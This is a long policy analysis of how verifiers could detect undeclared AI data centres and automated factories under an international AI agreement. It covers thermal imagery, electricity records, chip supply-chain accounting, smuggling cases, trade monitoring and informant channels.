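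The study found no strong pattern while the reactors were off and concludes that a strong pattern is good evidence of operation. However, it describes only three images taken during interruptions. A method that gave a false alarm one time in three would still pass three such tests about 30% of the time. The surroundings also produced misleading heat. In July 2023 the warmest building was a foundry next to the reactor, so an analyst searching by heat alone would have picked the foundry. In January 2022 a warm patch appeared in the river, probably because low water had exposed sand and rocks to the sun.

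At Yongbyon, warm water from the cooling system was often a clearer sign of activity than the reactor building. Beyond Parallel (2021) found temperature variations of up to 4 °C in the river in autumn 2021. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* describes how the discharge kept a semicircle of water free of ice the following winter. An ordinary camera could also have photographed the open water.

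Sharper thermal images helped but did not settle whether North Korea's newer reactor was running. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) used SatVu images from late 2023 to examine the reactor, which is designed to produce 100 MW of heat. A night image showed a large plume of warm water, but the reactor dome and turbine hall barely stood out. The only warm spot on land appeared to be the electrical switchyard. The reactor might have been starting up at low power, or the operators might have been testing the cooling system with an oil heater while drawing electricity from the grid. A warm switchyard shows that current is flowing, but not whether it is entering or leaving the site.

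The most recent dispute is about deliberate concealment. Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea, reported that Landsat 9 measured the older reactor's building at −5 to −6 °C on 21 December 2025, colder than the river, which was at 0 to −1 °C. In an April image taken before a renovation, the reactor area had measured 22 to 23 °C, while its surroundings averaged 19 °C. An analysis in Daily NK suggests that North Korea added cladding to the roof and walls to hide the heat.

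The reactor was almost certainly running that month, because the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) describes hot water and steam coming from it on 5 December. But the cold reading is weak evidence of cladding. On a frosty day, many roofs will be colder than a flowing river, which stays close to 0 °C, and Landsat had often failed to detect the running reactor before the renovation. Even if North Korea did add cladding, the water and steam still indicated that the reactor was running.

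*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres because their heat is difficult to mask. Experience at Yongbyon gives reason for caution. An air-cooled data centre does not discharge warm water into a river, and one that pumps its heat into a large lake or the sea, an evasion the paper also mentions, may warm the water too little to notice. No published test appears to compare thermal images of many data centres with those of ordinary buildings.

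### Electricity records

An electricity meter measures the energy a site uses, regardless of what happens to the heat. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night than by day, whereas a data centre runs at a high and nearly constant level. Engineers measure how steady demand is with the load factor, average demand divided by peak demand. A data centre with a peak of 10 MW and an average of 9 MW has a load factor of 90%. A factory that draws 10 MW for eight hours a day, five days a week, and 2 MW the rest of the time averages 3.9 MW, so its load factor is 39%.

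With hourly power records for every large customer, an analyst could list those with a high load factor and remove the known sites. A site's power use also roughly indicates its computing capacity, since each H100-equivalent needs about 1 kW. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may be precise enough to detect only large violations.

Many lawful sites would be on the same list:

- **Other data centres.** Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from 2023 of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese and company-owned sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW.
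- **Cryptocurrency mines.** The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW each, and single sites reach 500 MW.
- **Aluminium smelters.** A smelter needs roughly 14 MWh for each tonne of metal, so one that makes 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 MW day and night. The United States has fewer than ten in operation, and they are easy to recognise.
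- **Cold stores.** A large frozen warehouse draws somewhere between a few hundred kilowatts and a few megawatts. Such warehouses are common.

Paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospitals also use power around the clock. An analyst looking for a 10 MW facility could still check each candidate one by one. The load of a 0.1 MW facility would match that of a mid-size business with refrigeration or telecoms equipment, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers.

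Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest of these to distinguish from AI data centres because they are also buildings full of computers. An owner could declare an AI data centre as a mine, and its electricity use and heat would be consistent with the declaration. Miners often switch off when electricity is expensive, which the operator of a costly AI cluster would be reluctant to do. A declared bitcoin mine that ran through every price spike would deserve a closer look, although a cheap fixed-price power contract would also explain it.

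### Who holds the records

A foreign inspector can see electricity records only if a utility keeps them and the utility or its government hands them over. If the violator is a company and the government wants to enforce the rules, checking these records may be the cheapest detection method, because the utility already bills the site and knows its address. But if the violator is a state that owns the grid, it supplies the records itself and can falsify them by deleting a customer or listing a smelter that does not exist.

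The alternatives are to steal the grid data or to measure the grid independently, and Wasil and colleagues consider both. Regional totals would be of little help. Suppose a province uses 30,000 MW on average and loses 5% of it in the lines. If engineers know those losses only to within a tenth, the uncertainty is 150 MW, enough to hide fifteen 10 MW data centres.

The physical grid connection is harder to falsify than the records. A site of 100 MW usually needs a high-voltage line and its own substation, both visible in ordinary images, and a sharp thermal image can show whether the transformers are under load. A substation far too large for the warehouse it serves is a good reason to ask questions. But a site of a few megawatts can often use the same kind of connection as its neighbours on an industrial estate.

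An owner can also avoid the grid by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a fairly simple way to evade power monitoring at any scale, and it may attract less notice as governments encourage data centres to bring their own generation. But on-site generation produces other detectable signs. A generator that turns 40% of its fuel into electricity burns 25 MW of fuel to supply 10 MW, so the site releases two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power, part of it through very hot exhaust stacks. A diesel generator of this size would need about 60,000 litres of fuel a day, or roughly two large road tankers. A gas pipeline would avoid the deliveries but would require construction. Solar panels would need roughly 0.5 to 1 square kilometre of land, and batteries for the night.

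A data centre would be harder to detect inside a power station, another evasion method that Wasil and colleagues list. It can take its electricity before the supply reaches any customer's meter. A station that generates 1,000 MW at 40% efficiency already releases 1,500 MW of heat, so a 10 MW data centre would add less than 1%. No satellite would detect the missing output, but the station's engineers could notice it.

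### A data centre, a centrifuge plant and a factory

How much power a site uses has little to do with how important it is. Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope that bombs need, are the standard example. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Enriching enough uranium for one bomb, about 25 kg at weapons grade, takes roughly 5,000 SWU. Even at 200 kWh per SWU, which is high for modern machines, a plant that produced this amount in a year would use:

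5,000 × 200 kWh = 1,000,000 kWh a year ≈ 114 kW on average

That is about as much as a container-sized data centre of 100 H100-equivalents uses. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needs more than ten times as much electricity.

The next table compares the three sites. The factory has the floor area of Xiaomi's phone plant in Changping. The factory's load and the centrifuge hall's floor area are assumed for the comparison.

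| Site | Average power | Floor area | Heat per square metre | Daily pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 10 MW | 2,000 m² | 5,000 W | Nearly flat |
| Centrifuge plant, one bomb's worth a year | 0.1 MW | 5,000 m² | About 20 W | Nearly flat |
| Automated assembly plant | 8 MW | 81,000 m² | About 100 W | Depends on production |

Yongbyon also has a centrifuge plant, which UN experts judged to be running continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024. Beyond Parallel found a strong heat pattern there in twelve of the months it studied and a weak one or none in fourteen. The dates suggest much of the heat came from the sun. All eight images from December, January and February showed a weak pattern or none, although a building that generates its own heat should stand out more against cold ground. The seasonal adjustment may not have removed the effect of the plant's dark,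 closely spaced roofs. Someone who did not already know the building held centrifuges would have learned very little from these images.

The assembly plant uses much more power but gives the analyst no better clue. It releases 100 W of heat per square metre, a tenth of peak sunlight, and a staffed factory with the same machines would release almost exactly as much. Turning off the lights would save only 5 W per square metre, or about 0.4 MW in a plant of this size, and changes in production could easily mask that difference.

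Hourly electricity records might show signs of automation that thermal images cannot. In a staffed plant, demand often dips at meal breaks and shift changes and falls on public holidays. If those dips disappeared at an established factory and it began to run at full load through the New Year holiday, the owner might have automated it. No one appears to have tested this. Plants with three shifts also run at night, staggered breaks smooth out the dips, and the owner could use a large battery to imitate the old pattern.

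Among automated sites, heat and power are useful mainly for finding large data centres. A site of 100 MW or more would be difficult to run without a conspicuous grid connection or power plant. A 10 MW site should stand out in unfalsified electricity records, but not reliably in thermal images. Below about 1 MW, neither records nor thermal images help much. An automated foundry or smelter would be easy to find, but for the same reasons as a staffed one. At power stations, warm water and steam can show that a plant is running, but not who controls it. For hidden computing, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factories that make them instead of relying on detecting secret buildings.

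## Tracing equipment through trade and supply chains

The owner of a hidden data centre can disguise the building and generate the power on site, but somebody still had to make the chips and deliver them. Tracing them works like stocktaking in a warehouse:

units missing = units made − units located − units scrapped

Suppose chip makers have delivered 1,000,000 chips, inspectors have found 940,000 in declared data centres, and recyclers have destroyed 20,000. The other 40,000 are missing. They could be anywhere, in one place or several, but no hidden site can contain more than 40,000.

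### Counting the world's AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten try this calculation with public estimates. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

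Their paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The 15.7 million figure also matches Epoch AI's estimates. Five large American companies own an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power, or 14.3 million H100-equivalents, and adding the cloud company CoreWeave (0.85 million) and xAI (0.55 million) gives 15.7 million.

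Inspectors count physical chips, so a shortfall measured in H100-equivalents doesn't tell them how many chips to look for. Epoch AI converts about 148,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into 47,000 H100-equivalents, while each TPUv7, among Google's newest chips in the data, counts as 2.3. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be about three million A100s or 430,000 TPUv7s. A treaty body would need to record both the number of chips and their capacity.

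The calculation also counts a chip as located once its owner is known, but the owner may have data centres in several countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where the chips are. If only chips at a site in Epoch's data centre catalogue counted as located, most of the world's stock would count as missing.

There is no figure for scrapped chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because most of the stock is recent. This approach will become less accurate as the chips age. A violator could also report working chips as scrap, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction or examine the remains.

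### How accurate the count must be

A 1% error in a total of 20.2 million units is about 200,000 units, twice the size of a 100,000-unit cluster. The public estimates are much less accurate than that. Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two.

A bookkeeping mistake alone can distort an estimate of who owns how many chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the team had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners, which inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That error is as large as the whole unexplained remainder in Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation.

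Stocks in transit add uncertainty. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership figures. Delivered chips may spend weeks or months with a server assembler or in storage before anyone installs them.

A missing cluster also becomes harder to notice as the industry grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the 20.2 million the calculation started with. Each quarter, a 100,000-unit cluster is a smaller share of the total, so inspectors would need a more accurate count to detect its absence.

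Governments could ask the few chipmakers how many chips they shipped, which would give a far more accurate count than outside researchers can infer from company accounts and analysts' estimates. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins its logic chips to memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield.

The three makers of high-bandwidth memory could provide a second count. Each H100 carries five stacks of this memory. If the memory makers had sold 5 million stacks for H100s, enough for a million chips, and the chip maker reported only 800,000 finished chips, the chip maker would have to account for the other million stacks. Some would be spares or rejects. Hiding the rest would require false records at several companies in different countries.

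Tracing equipment through trade works least well in a country that makes its own chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. Outsiders can estimate how many of these chips exist, but not which companies have them.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is a practical test of whether a concentrated industry can track its products. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

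Public allegations of smuggling cover about 280,000 H100-equivalents. To account for undetected smuggling, the study assumes that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. It bases this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the wide range mostly reflects how little is known about undetected smuggling.

A second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells, has a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on diverted shipments. The two are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The evidence about sellers is also rough. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the data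 patchy and probably unreliable.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, the accounting method worked when applied to a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The United States is criminally investigating Megaspeed, which says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The comparison was possible because the seller had records and someone inspected the sites.

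In the other case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that to China, and the charges have not been proved in court. According to prosecutors, the front company could not have stored or used the servers it ordered. Epoch AI estimates that they amounted to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would need over 100 MW of power. Comparing the order with the buyer's grid connection might have exposed the problem before delivery.

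Smugglers have also learned to deceive inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites an investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other equipment when they received notice of an inspection. An inspector who only read the labels would have found nothing missing.

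These cases show that having few chip makers is not enough, because chips pass through many server assemblers and small cloud companies after leaving the factory. The cases are less conclusive about the system that Koopmanschap and Barten propose, in which every new chip would go straight into a monitored facility. The US bureau that enforces the current controls has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

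### Location checks

A location check asks the chip itself to answer. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away from it. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore and could not appear to be in Singapore.

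Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that delay-based location checks have already worked in demonstrations on H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that the main weakness is the chip's secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server, which can then reply in the chip's place. A chip that never goes online also gives no location, although failing to respond would put it on the list of missing units.

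In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some means of verifying where advanced chips are. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), which Congress had not yet passed.

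The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, has publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. According to Infobae, it did confirm that a monitoring tool it introduced in December 2025 can show which country a customer's chips are in.

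Company declarations or periodic on-site audits could satisfy the bill instead of electronic checks, depending on what the Commerce Department requires. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that predictable audits give owners time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the copied serial numbers support the point.

The law would also cover much less than a treaty between the United States and China, which would have to include both countries' domestic stocks of chips. The committee's text applies to chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are outside American control.

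### Robots and their parts

Counting robots is much less useful than counting chips. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and estimated that about 4.7 million were in use. A 1% error in that estimate could hide 47,000 robots, enough for 67 plants like Xiaomi's car plant, which has about 700. A 1% error in a count of the world's AI chips could hide enough for two clusters of 100,000.

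The number in use is also an estimate, based on the federation's assumption that a robot leaves service after twelve years. If robots lasted fifteen years, the total would rise by roughly 450,000, because it would include those installed from 2010 to 2012. Dealers also buy robots from closing car plants, refurbish them and sell them abroad, and no international register records where they go.

Tracing the parts inside a robot might seem easier. Each joint has a motor, a servo drive that controls the motor's position and speed, and a precision gearbox that turns the motor's fast rotation into slow, exact movement. A controller coordinates the joints.

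| Item | Makers | Other uses | What helps or hinders tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chip | One dominant manufacturer, three memory suppliers | Few outside data centres | Makers' records; a chip can hold a secret key |
| Industrial robot | Four long-established groups and dozens of Chinese firms | Staffed factories of every kind | Serial number on a plate; makers' service records |
| Precision gearbox | Two Japanese leaders, with growing Chinese competition | Machine tools, medical equipment, antennas | Hard to check once inside a robot |
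| Servo drive | Dozens | Packaging machines, printing presses, lifts | Many sales go through distributors |
| Controller | Several large groups and many small ones | Almost any automated machine | An ordinary industrial computer can replace it |

Gearboxes are the closest equivalent to high-bandwidth memory. The Japanese company Nabtesco claims about 60% of the world market for gearboxes in robots' larger joints, and another Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, has long led the market for those in smaller joints. A typical robot arm has six joints, so the robots installed in 2024 needed up to 3.25 million gearboxes. The sales records of these two companies would once have given a reasonable estimate of robot production. They are less useful now that Chinese companies make their own gearboxes and supply more than half of the robots installed in China.

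Even an exact count of robots would be weak evidence of an undeclared facility, because lawful factories use the same robots. A treaty body could notice that 700 were missing only if it knew where millions of others were, and their owners would have to report every sale and transfer. AI chips are easier to track, since the body could cover 71% of the world's computing power by auditing five companies.

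Location checks are also possible for factory equipment. Because high-precision machine tools can make weapons parts, several Japanese companies fit them with a sensor that locks the machine if someone moves it. The machine then stays locked until the maker releases it. A similar lock on robots would make it harder to equip a secret plant with second-hand machines, but it would not detect an existing plant that began running without operators if the robots stayed in place.

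The companies that design and install production lines might provide better evidence. A contract for automatic tool changers, unmanned carts and remote fault clearance suggests that the customer intends to run the line without people. But lawful dark factories buy the same services, and large manufacturers can do the work themselves.

### Purchases that do not fit

The IAEA faces a similar problem with equipment that has both nuclear and ordinary uses. It cannot count every vacuum pump in the world, so it looks for purchases that do not fit what a state has declared.

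Under the Additional Protocol, states report exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, including the quantity and destination, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm them. If one state reports selling centrifuge parts to another that has declared no enrichment, the agency has a clear discrepancy to pursue. The list covers equipment made specially for nuclear use but leaves out many of the pumps, metals and electronics that a secret programme would also need.

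A false explanation can be enough to obtain these goods. In 1978 a British subsidiary of Emerson Electric supplied Pakistan with inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. The buyers said the inverters were going to a textile mill, but they were for uranium centrifuges. After a member of parliament asked about the sale, Britain put such inverters under export control. Pakistan's buyers then ordered components through small firms in Canada so that Pakistan could assemble its own. Servo drives contain much the same kind of electronics, and a buyer could credibly say they were for a factory.

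### The Khan network

The most important test of trade monitoring is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the mid-1970s he took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco. He then led Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, and the network divided the work among several countries. A factory in Malaysia machined the parts, Turkish workshops assembled motors and electronics, and a South African company built the pipework for the uranium gas. Trading companies in Dubai received many of the goods and sent them on under false descriptions. The Malaysian manufacturer later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Few suppliers saw more than their own share of the order,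 and export-control officials did not watch Malaysia closely for centrifuge parts.

American and British intelligence agencies uncovered A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network by penetrating it, partly through paid informants, and not through trade monitoring. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The searchers missed another container, and it reached Libya in March 2004. The IAEA learnt the extent of Libya's nuclear weapons programme only after Libya renounced it in December 2003.

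Trade records were more useful afterwards. Inspectors compared invoices and shipping papers with the equipment in Libya's warehouses and asked suppliers what they had delivered and to whom. This helped them reconstruct the network and check what its other customers had told them. Iraq had also used front companies before 1991, so the agency had good reason to expect to see them again.

### Refused orders, customs records and payments

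After the Khan network's exposure, the IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade and began asking companies, through their governments, to share suspicious enquiries. Reports of refused orders are especially valuable because they show what a buyer still lacks, and refused orders don't appear in customs records. Suppose a German company turns down an order for unusual valves, and two months later a Japanese company receives the same specification from a different trading firm. Neither company knows about the other enquiry, but an analyst who saw both would suspect a single project. This kind of analysis depends on voluntary reporting, and some companies would rather not disclose who approaches them.

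Customs records cover completed sales, and an analyst can compare the exporting country's figures with the importing country's. If the exporter reports sending 1,200 robots and the importer reports receiving 900, the missing 300 could have gone to an undeclared plant. They could also have arrived in the next calendar year, continued to a third country or entered under another customs code. Customs codes describe broad classes of goods, so they seldom distinguish a robot for a dark factory from any other robot.

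Payment records can link companies that appear unrelated. Several trading firms may use one bank account, or a firm with two employees may receive a transfer large enough to equip a factory. But a bank in the violator's country may refuse to help, and a state that buys from domestic suppliers need not make foreign payments. Only two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence.

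These methods would work best against a front company that suddenly ordered hundreds of robots but had no factory to put them in, and much less well against an established car maker that bought the same robots as part of an ordinary expansion. A supplier to Khan's network could have asked why an oil company needed such precise parts, but a robot dealer would have no reason to question the car maker's order.

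## Workers, informants and open sources

A company's order for robots does not show how many people will work beside them. But workers commute, and an analyst outside the fence can often see signs of this. Workers are also potential witnesses. If an owner automated a plant using only new software, there would be no unusual deliveries, but the operators who lost their jobs would know what had changed.

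### Signs of a workforce

A factory with a thousand workers needs a large car park, buses, a railway station or dormitories. It usually has a canteen, and traffic at its gates peaks at shift changes. These signs vary with local habits. Many Chinese factories house workers on site, so a fully staffed plant may have few cars. Slashdot's *New Silicon Valley Extreme* describes a bus that leaves the Californian farm town of Salida at 2:30 a.m. and takes workers about 100 kilometres to Tesla's car factory in Fremont for the 4 a.m. shift. Counting cars at Fremont would miss those workers, but an observer at the bus stop could work out when their shift begins.

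Software that counts cars in satellite images is more accurate on totals than on individual cars. In a test described in *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024), only about four in ten of the marked cars matched a real one, but the total for parked cars was within 3% of the true number because missed cars and false detections cancelled out. *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025) shows the same pattern for images with 30-centimetre resolution. The detector found 10,256 cars, missed more than 5,000 and marked more than 5,000 that did not exist, but its total was off by only about 6%.

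*An Investigation of Traffic Density Changes inside Wuhan during the COVID-19 Epidemic* (2020) notes that at a resolution of 0.9 metres, road markings and the edges of buildings resemble vehicles, and closely parked cars are hard to separate. The resulting errors may average out in a car park with thousands of spaces, but not in one with twenty.

The camera angle can also produce a false trend. In 2020 researchers at Harvard University reported that the car parks of six hospitals in Wuhan had filled up from August 2019, and suggested that the coronavirus might already have been spreading. They used 111 images taken over 28 months, according to DW's *COVID-19 may have been spreading since August*, or about one per hospital every six weeks. BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020) found that tall buildings hid part of a car park in one image but not in a later one taken from another angle, so the later image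 would show more cars even if none had arrived. One hospital had an underground car park. The researchers had not looked at other cities, so they could not rule out a general rise in traffic.

Car counts can still be informative. Katona, Painter and colleagues found in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* that investors with satellite data on major retailers traded on it profitably, especially before bad quarterly results. According to Quartz, the data came from two companies that count cars in car parks. Counts at a single suspect factory are less reliable, because errors can't offset each other as they tend to across a large retailer's hundreds of shops, and because the factory's operator, unlike the retailers, may be trying to mislead analysts.

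*Tesla Auto Manufacturing Plants in California & Shanghai* uses radar to track how full the car parks are at the Fremont factory. Its index fell in the second quarter of 2020 and had recovered by June, but it would also rise if the car parks held new cars awaiting delivery as well as workers' cars.

Lighting is a poor guide to staffing. Bilicka and Seidel (2026), in *Measuring firm activity from outer space*, studied 684 car factories around early 2020, when the pandemic closed almost all of them. They compared each factory's light at night with the same dates in 2019 and allowed for changes in the surrounding area. Nearly all the workers had gone, yet the light fell by only about 14% in the first week and by 7% on average over three weeks. Most of the light came from the site itself rather than the activity there. The method also fails for small sites because each pixel is about 500 metres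 wide, and Xiaomi's phone plant in Changping would fill only a third of one.

### Counting phones

Phone locations provide a more direct count of people. In 2018, after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to work around the clock on the Model 3 car, the data company Thasos mapped the boundary of the 370-acre Fremont site and examined the smartphone locations recorded inside it. *Your Smartphone's Location Data Is Worth Big Money to Wall Street* (Wall Street Journal, 2018) reports that the data showed the overnight shift growing by 30% from June to October. The locations came from about 1,000 apps, according to Slashdot's *What Your Phone is Telling Wall Street*. Tesla later reported a rare profit, after Model 3 production nearly doubled in three months.

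Thasos was probably right that the night shift had grown, but there seems to be no public staff count to check the 30% against. Contractors or visitors would also have raised the number. The total workforce may even have shrunk, since LayoffTracker's *Tesla Inc* shows that the company gave notice of 420 layoffs at Fremont, effective that August.

A better test comes from a car-parts plant in an unnamed European country that closed in December 2006, cutting about 1,100 jobs. For *Tracking Employment Shocks Using Mobile Phone Data*, Toole, Lin and colleagues (2015) used call records from a phone company with about 15% of the market. They added up the daily calls that 1,955 regular users made through the three masts nearest the plant, then used a model to find the date on which calls dropped most sharply, which matched the date of the closure.

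They then compared how often each user called from near the plant in the 50 days before the closure and afterwards, and estimated the probability that the user had lost a job there:

probability = 0.058 × A ÷ (0.058 × A + 0.942 × B)

A measures how well the user's change fits the typical drop among dismissed workers, 29 percentage points, and B measures how well it fits no real change. The 0.058 is the model's estimate of the share of regular users who were dismissed workers. Someone who called on 40% of days before the closure and 8% afterwards would have a probability of over 99% of being a dismissed worker. For someone whose share fell from 40% to 25%, the probability would be about 7%.

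The method gave 143 users a probability above 50%, equal to 13% of the workforce and close to the phone company's market share. Toole and colleagues had no employment records to confirm that any of them had worked at the factory, but the same users had also stopped calling from the area for two weeks about four months earlier, during a planned factory holiday. This supports the result, but it also means a holiday and a closure look alike until people return.

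Phone data works much less well for a small crew. The Tokyo data in *Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks* (2026) covers 329,149 phones, or about 3.5% of the city's working-age population. With that coverage, an analyst would expect to see 35 phones from a factory of 1,000 workers. For a plant run by nine people, like the Philips shaver factory, the chance of seeing none is:

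0.965⁹ ≈ 73%

Analysts also have to infer where each phone's owner works. *The universality in urban commuting across and within cities* (2022) reports 93.0% accuracy for workplaces. In a district with 10,000 workers, a 7% error rate would put 700 at the wrong address, easily enough to hide a crew of nine. *HoWDe* (2025) warns that gaps in phone records bias these inferences, which few researchers have checked thoroughly.

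It may be more useful to follow a few specialists than to count everyone. The Intercept (2022) reported that Anomaly Six, a company that sells phone tracking, claimed to have found a phone aboard an American aircraft carrier at sea and traced it back to Norfolk, Virginia. If the method works as claimed, an analyst could start with phones at a firm that designs automated production lines and see which unmarked buildings its engineers visit. An owner could defeat this by banning phones, although a place where every visitor's phone stops transmitting might also attract attention.

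### What the absence of people can mean

A site with few workers could be automated, but there are many innocent explanations for low staffing. Comparing the number of workers with deliveries and power use rules out some of these explanations.

| What the site is | People arriving | Lorries | Power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed factory | Many | Steady | High, often with dips at breaks |
| Idle factory | Few | Few | Low |
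| Ordinary warehouse | Few | Steady | Low |
| Data centre | Few | Few after installation | High and nearly flat |
| Factory run by software | Few | Steady | High |
| Factory run by people elsewhere | Few | Steady | High |
| Factory run by software, with decoy staff | Many | Steady | High |

Power use helps to distinguish a working factory from an ordinary warehouse, and lorry traffic helps to distinguish it from a data centre. A cold store could still match a dark factory on all three measures. None of these measures shows whether a factory is run by software or by people elsewhere. For a plant like Ansteel's, an analyst would have to find the remote control centre and link it to the mill.

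Change over time is again more informative than a single reading. Suppose 900 people travel to a plant each day in January and 60 in December, while deliveries and power use stay the same. A fall in orders would have reduced all three, so automation becomes more likely. But the owner might instead have moved office staff elsewhere or bought in parts that workers used to assemble by hand. An analyst could check whether a second site gained several hundred people or a supplier began sending more lorries.

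This comparison could also expose a conversion that supply records miss. Toole and colleagues' method should be able to detect the departure of 840 workers whether or not the plant stays open. Plants that companies have publicly automated would be a good test of the method, but no one appears to have tried this.

It is fairly easy to fool any one of these methods with a fake workforce. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on an almost empty street. Phones that never left the factory would look suspicious, so the owner would have to have them taken to homes every evening. Hiring several hundred people to commute would be more convincing, but any of them could tell an inspector that there was no real work to do.

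### How informants reach a verifier

A person who knows about a hidden site can tell a foreign embassy, a journalist, an exile group or the inspectorate. For example, an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the enrichment site at Natanz. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, went to the Sunday Times in 1986 with about sixty photographs he had taken inside. Israeli agents abducted him before the newspaper published his account, and he spent eighteen years in prison.

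Wasil and colleagues propose five incentives for people who report violations of an AI agreement: legal protection specific to the industry, payment for verified information, anonymous channels, help with lawyers and job security, and international cooperation to protect people across borders. They note that potential informants include contractors and local residents as well as employees.

One precedent for paying informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. A treaty body could not copy this directly, because finding a secret factory does not produce a fine to pay the informant from. Member states would have to set up a reward fund in advance.

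Whistleblowers are even harder to protect when the violator is a state. A labour law that stops an employer from dismissing them is of little use if the state that controls the police is the violator. Baker and colleagues therefore include asylum or refugee status among the possible incentives. They also suggest that members regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not identify an informant. Employees could check the declarations about their own work and point out anything false. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on what employees could disclose.

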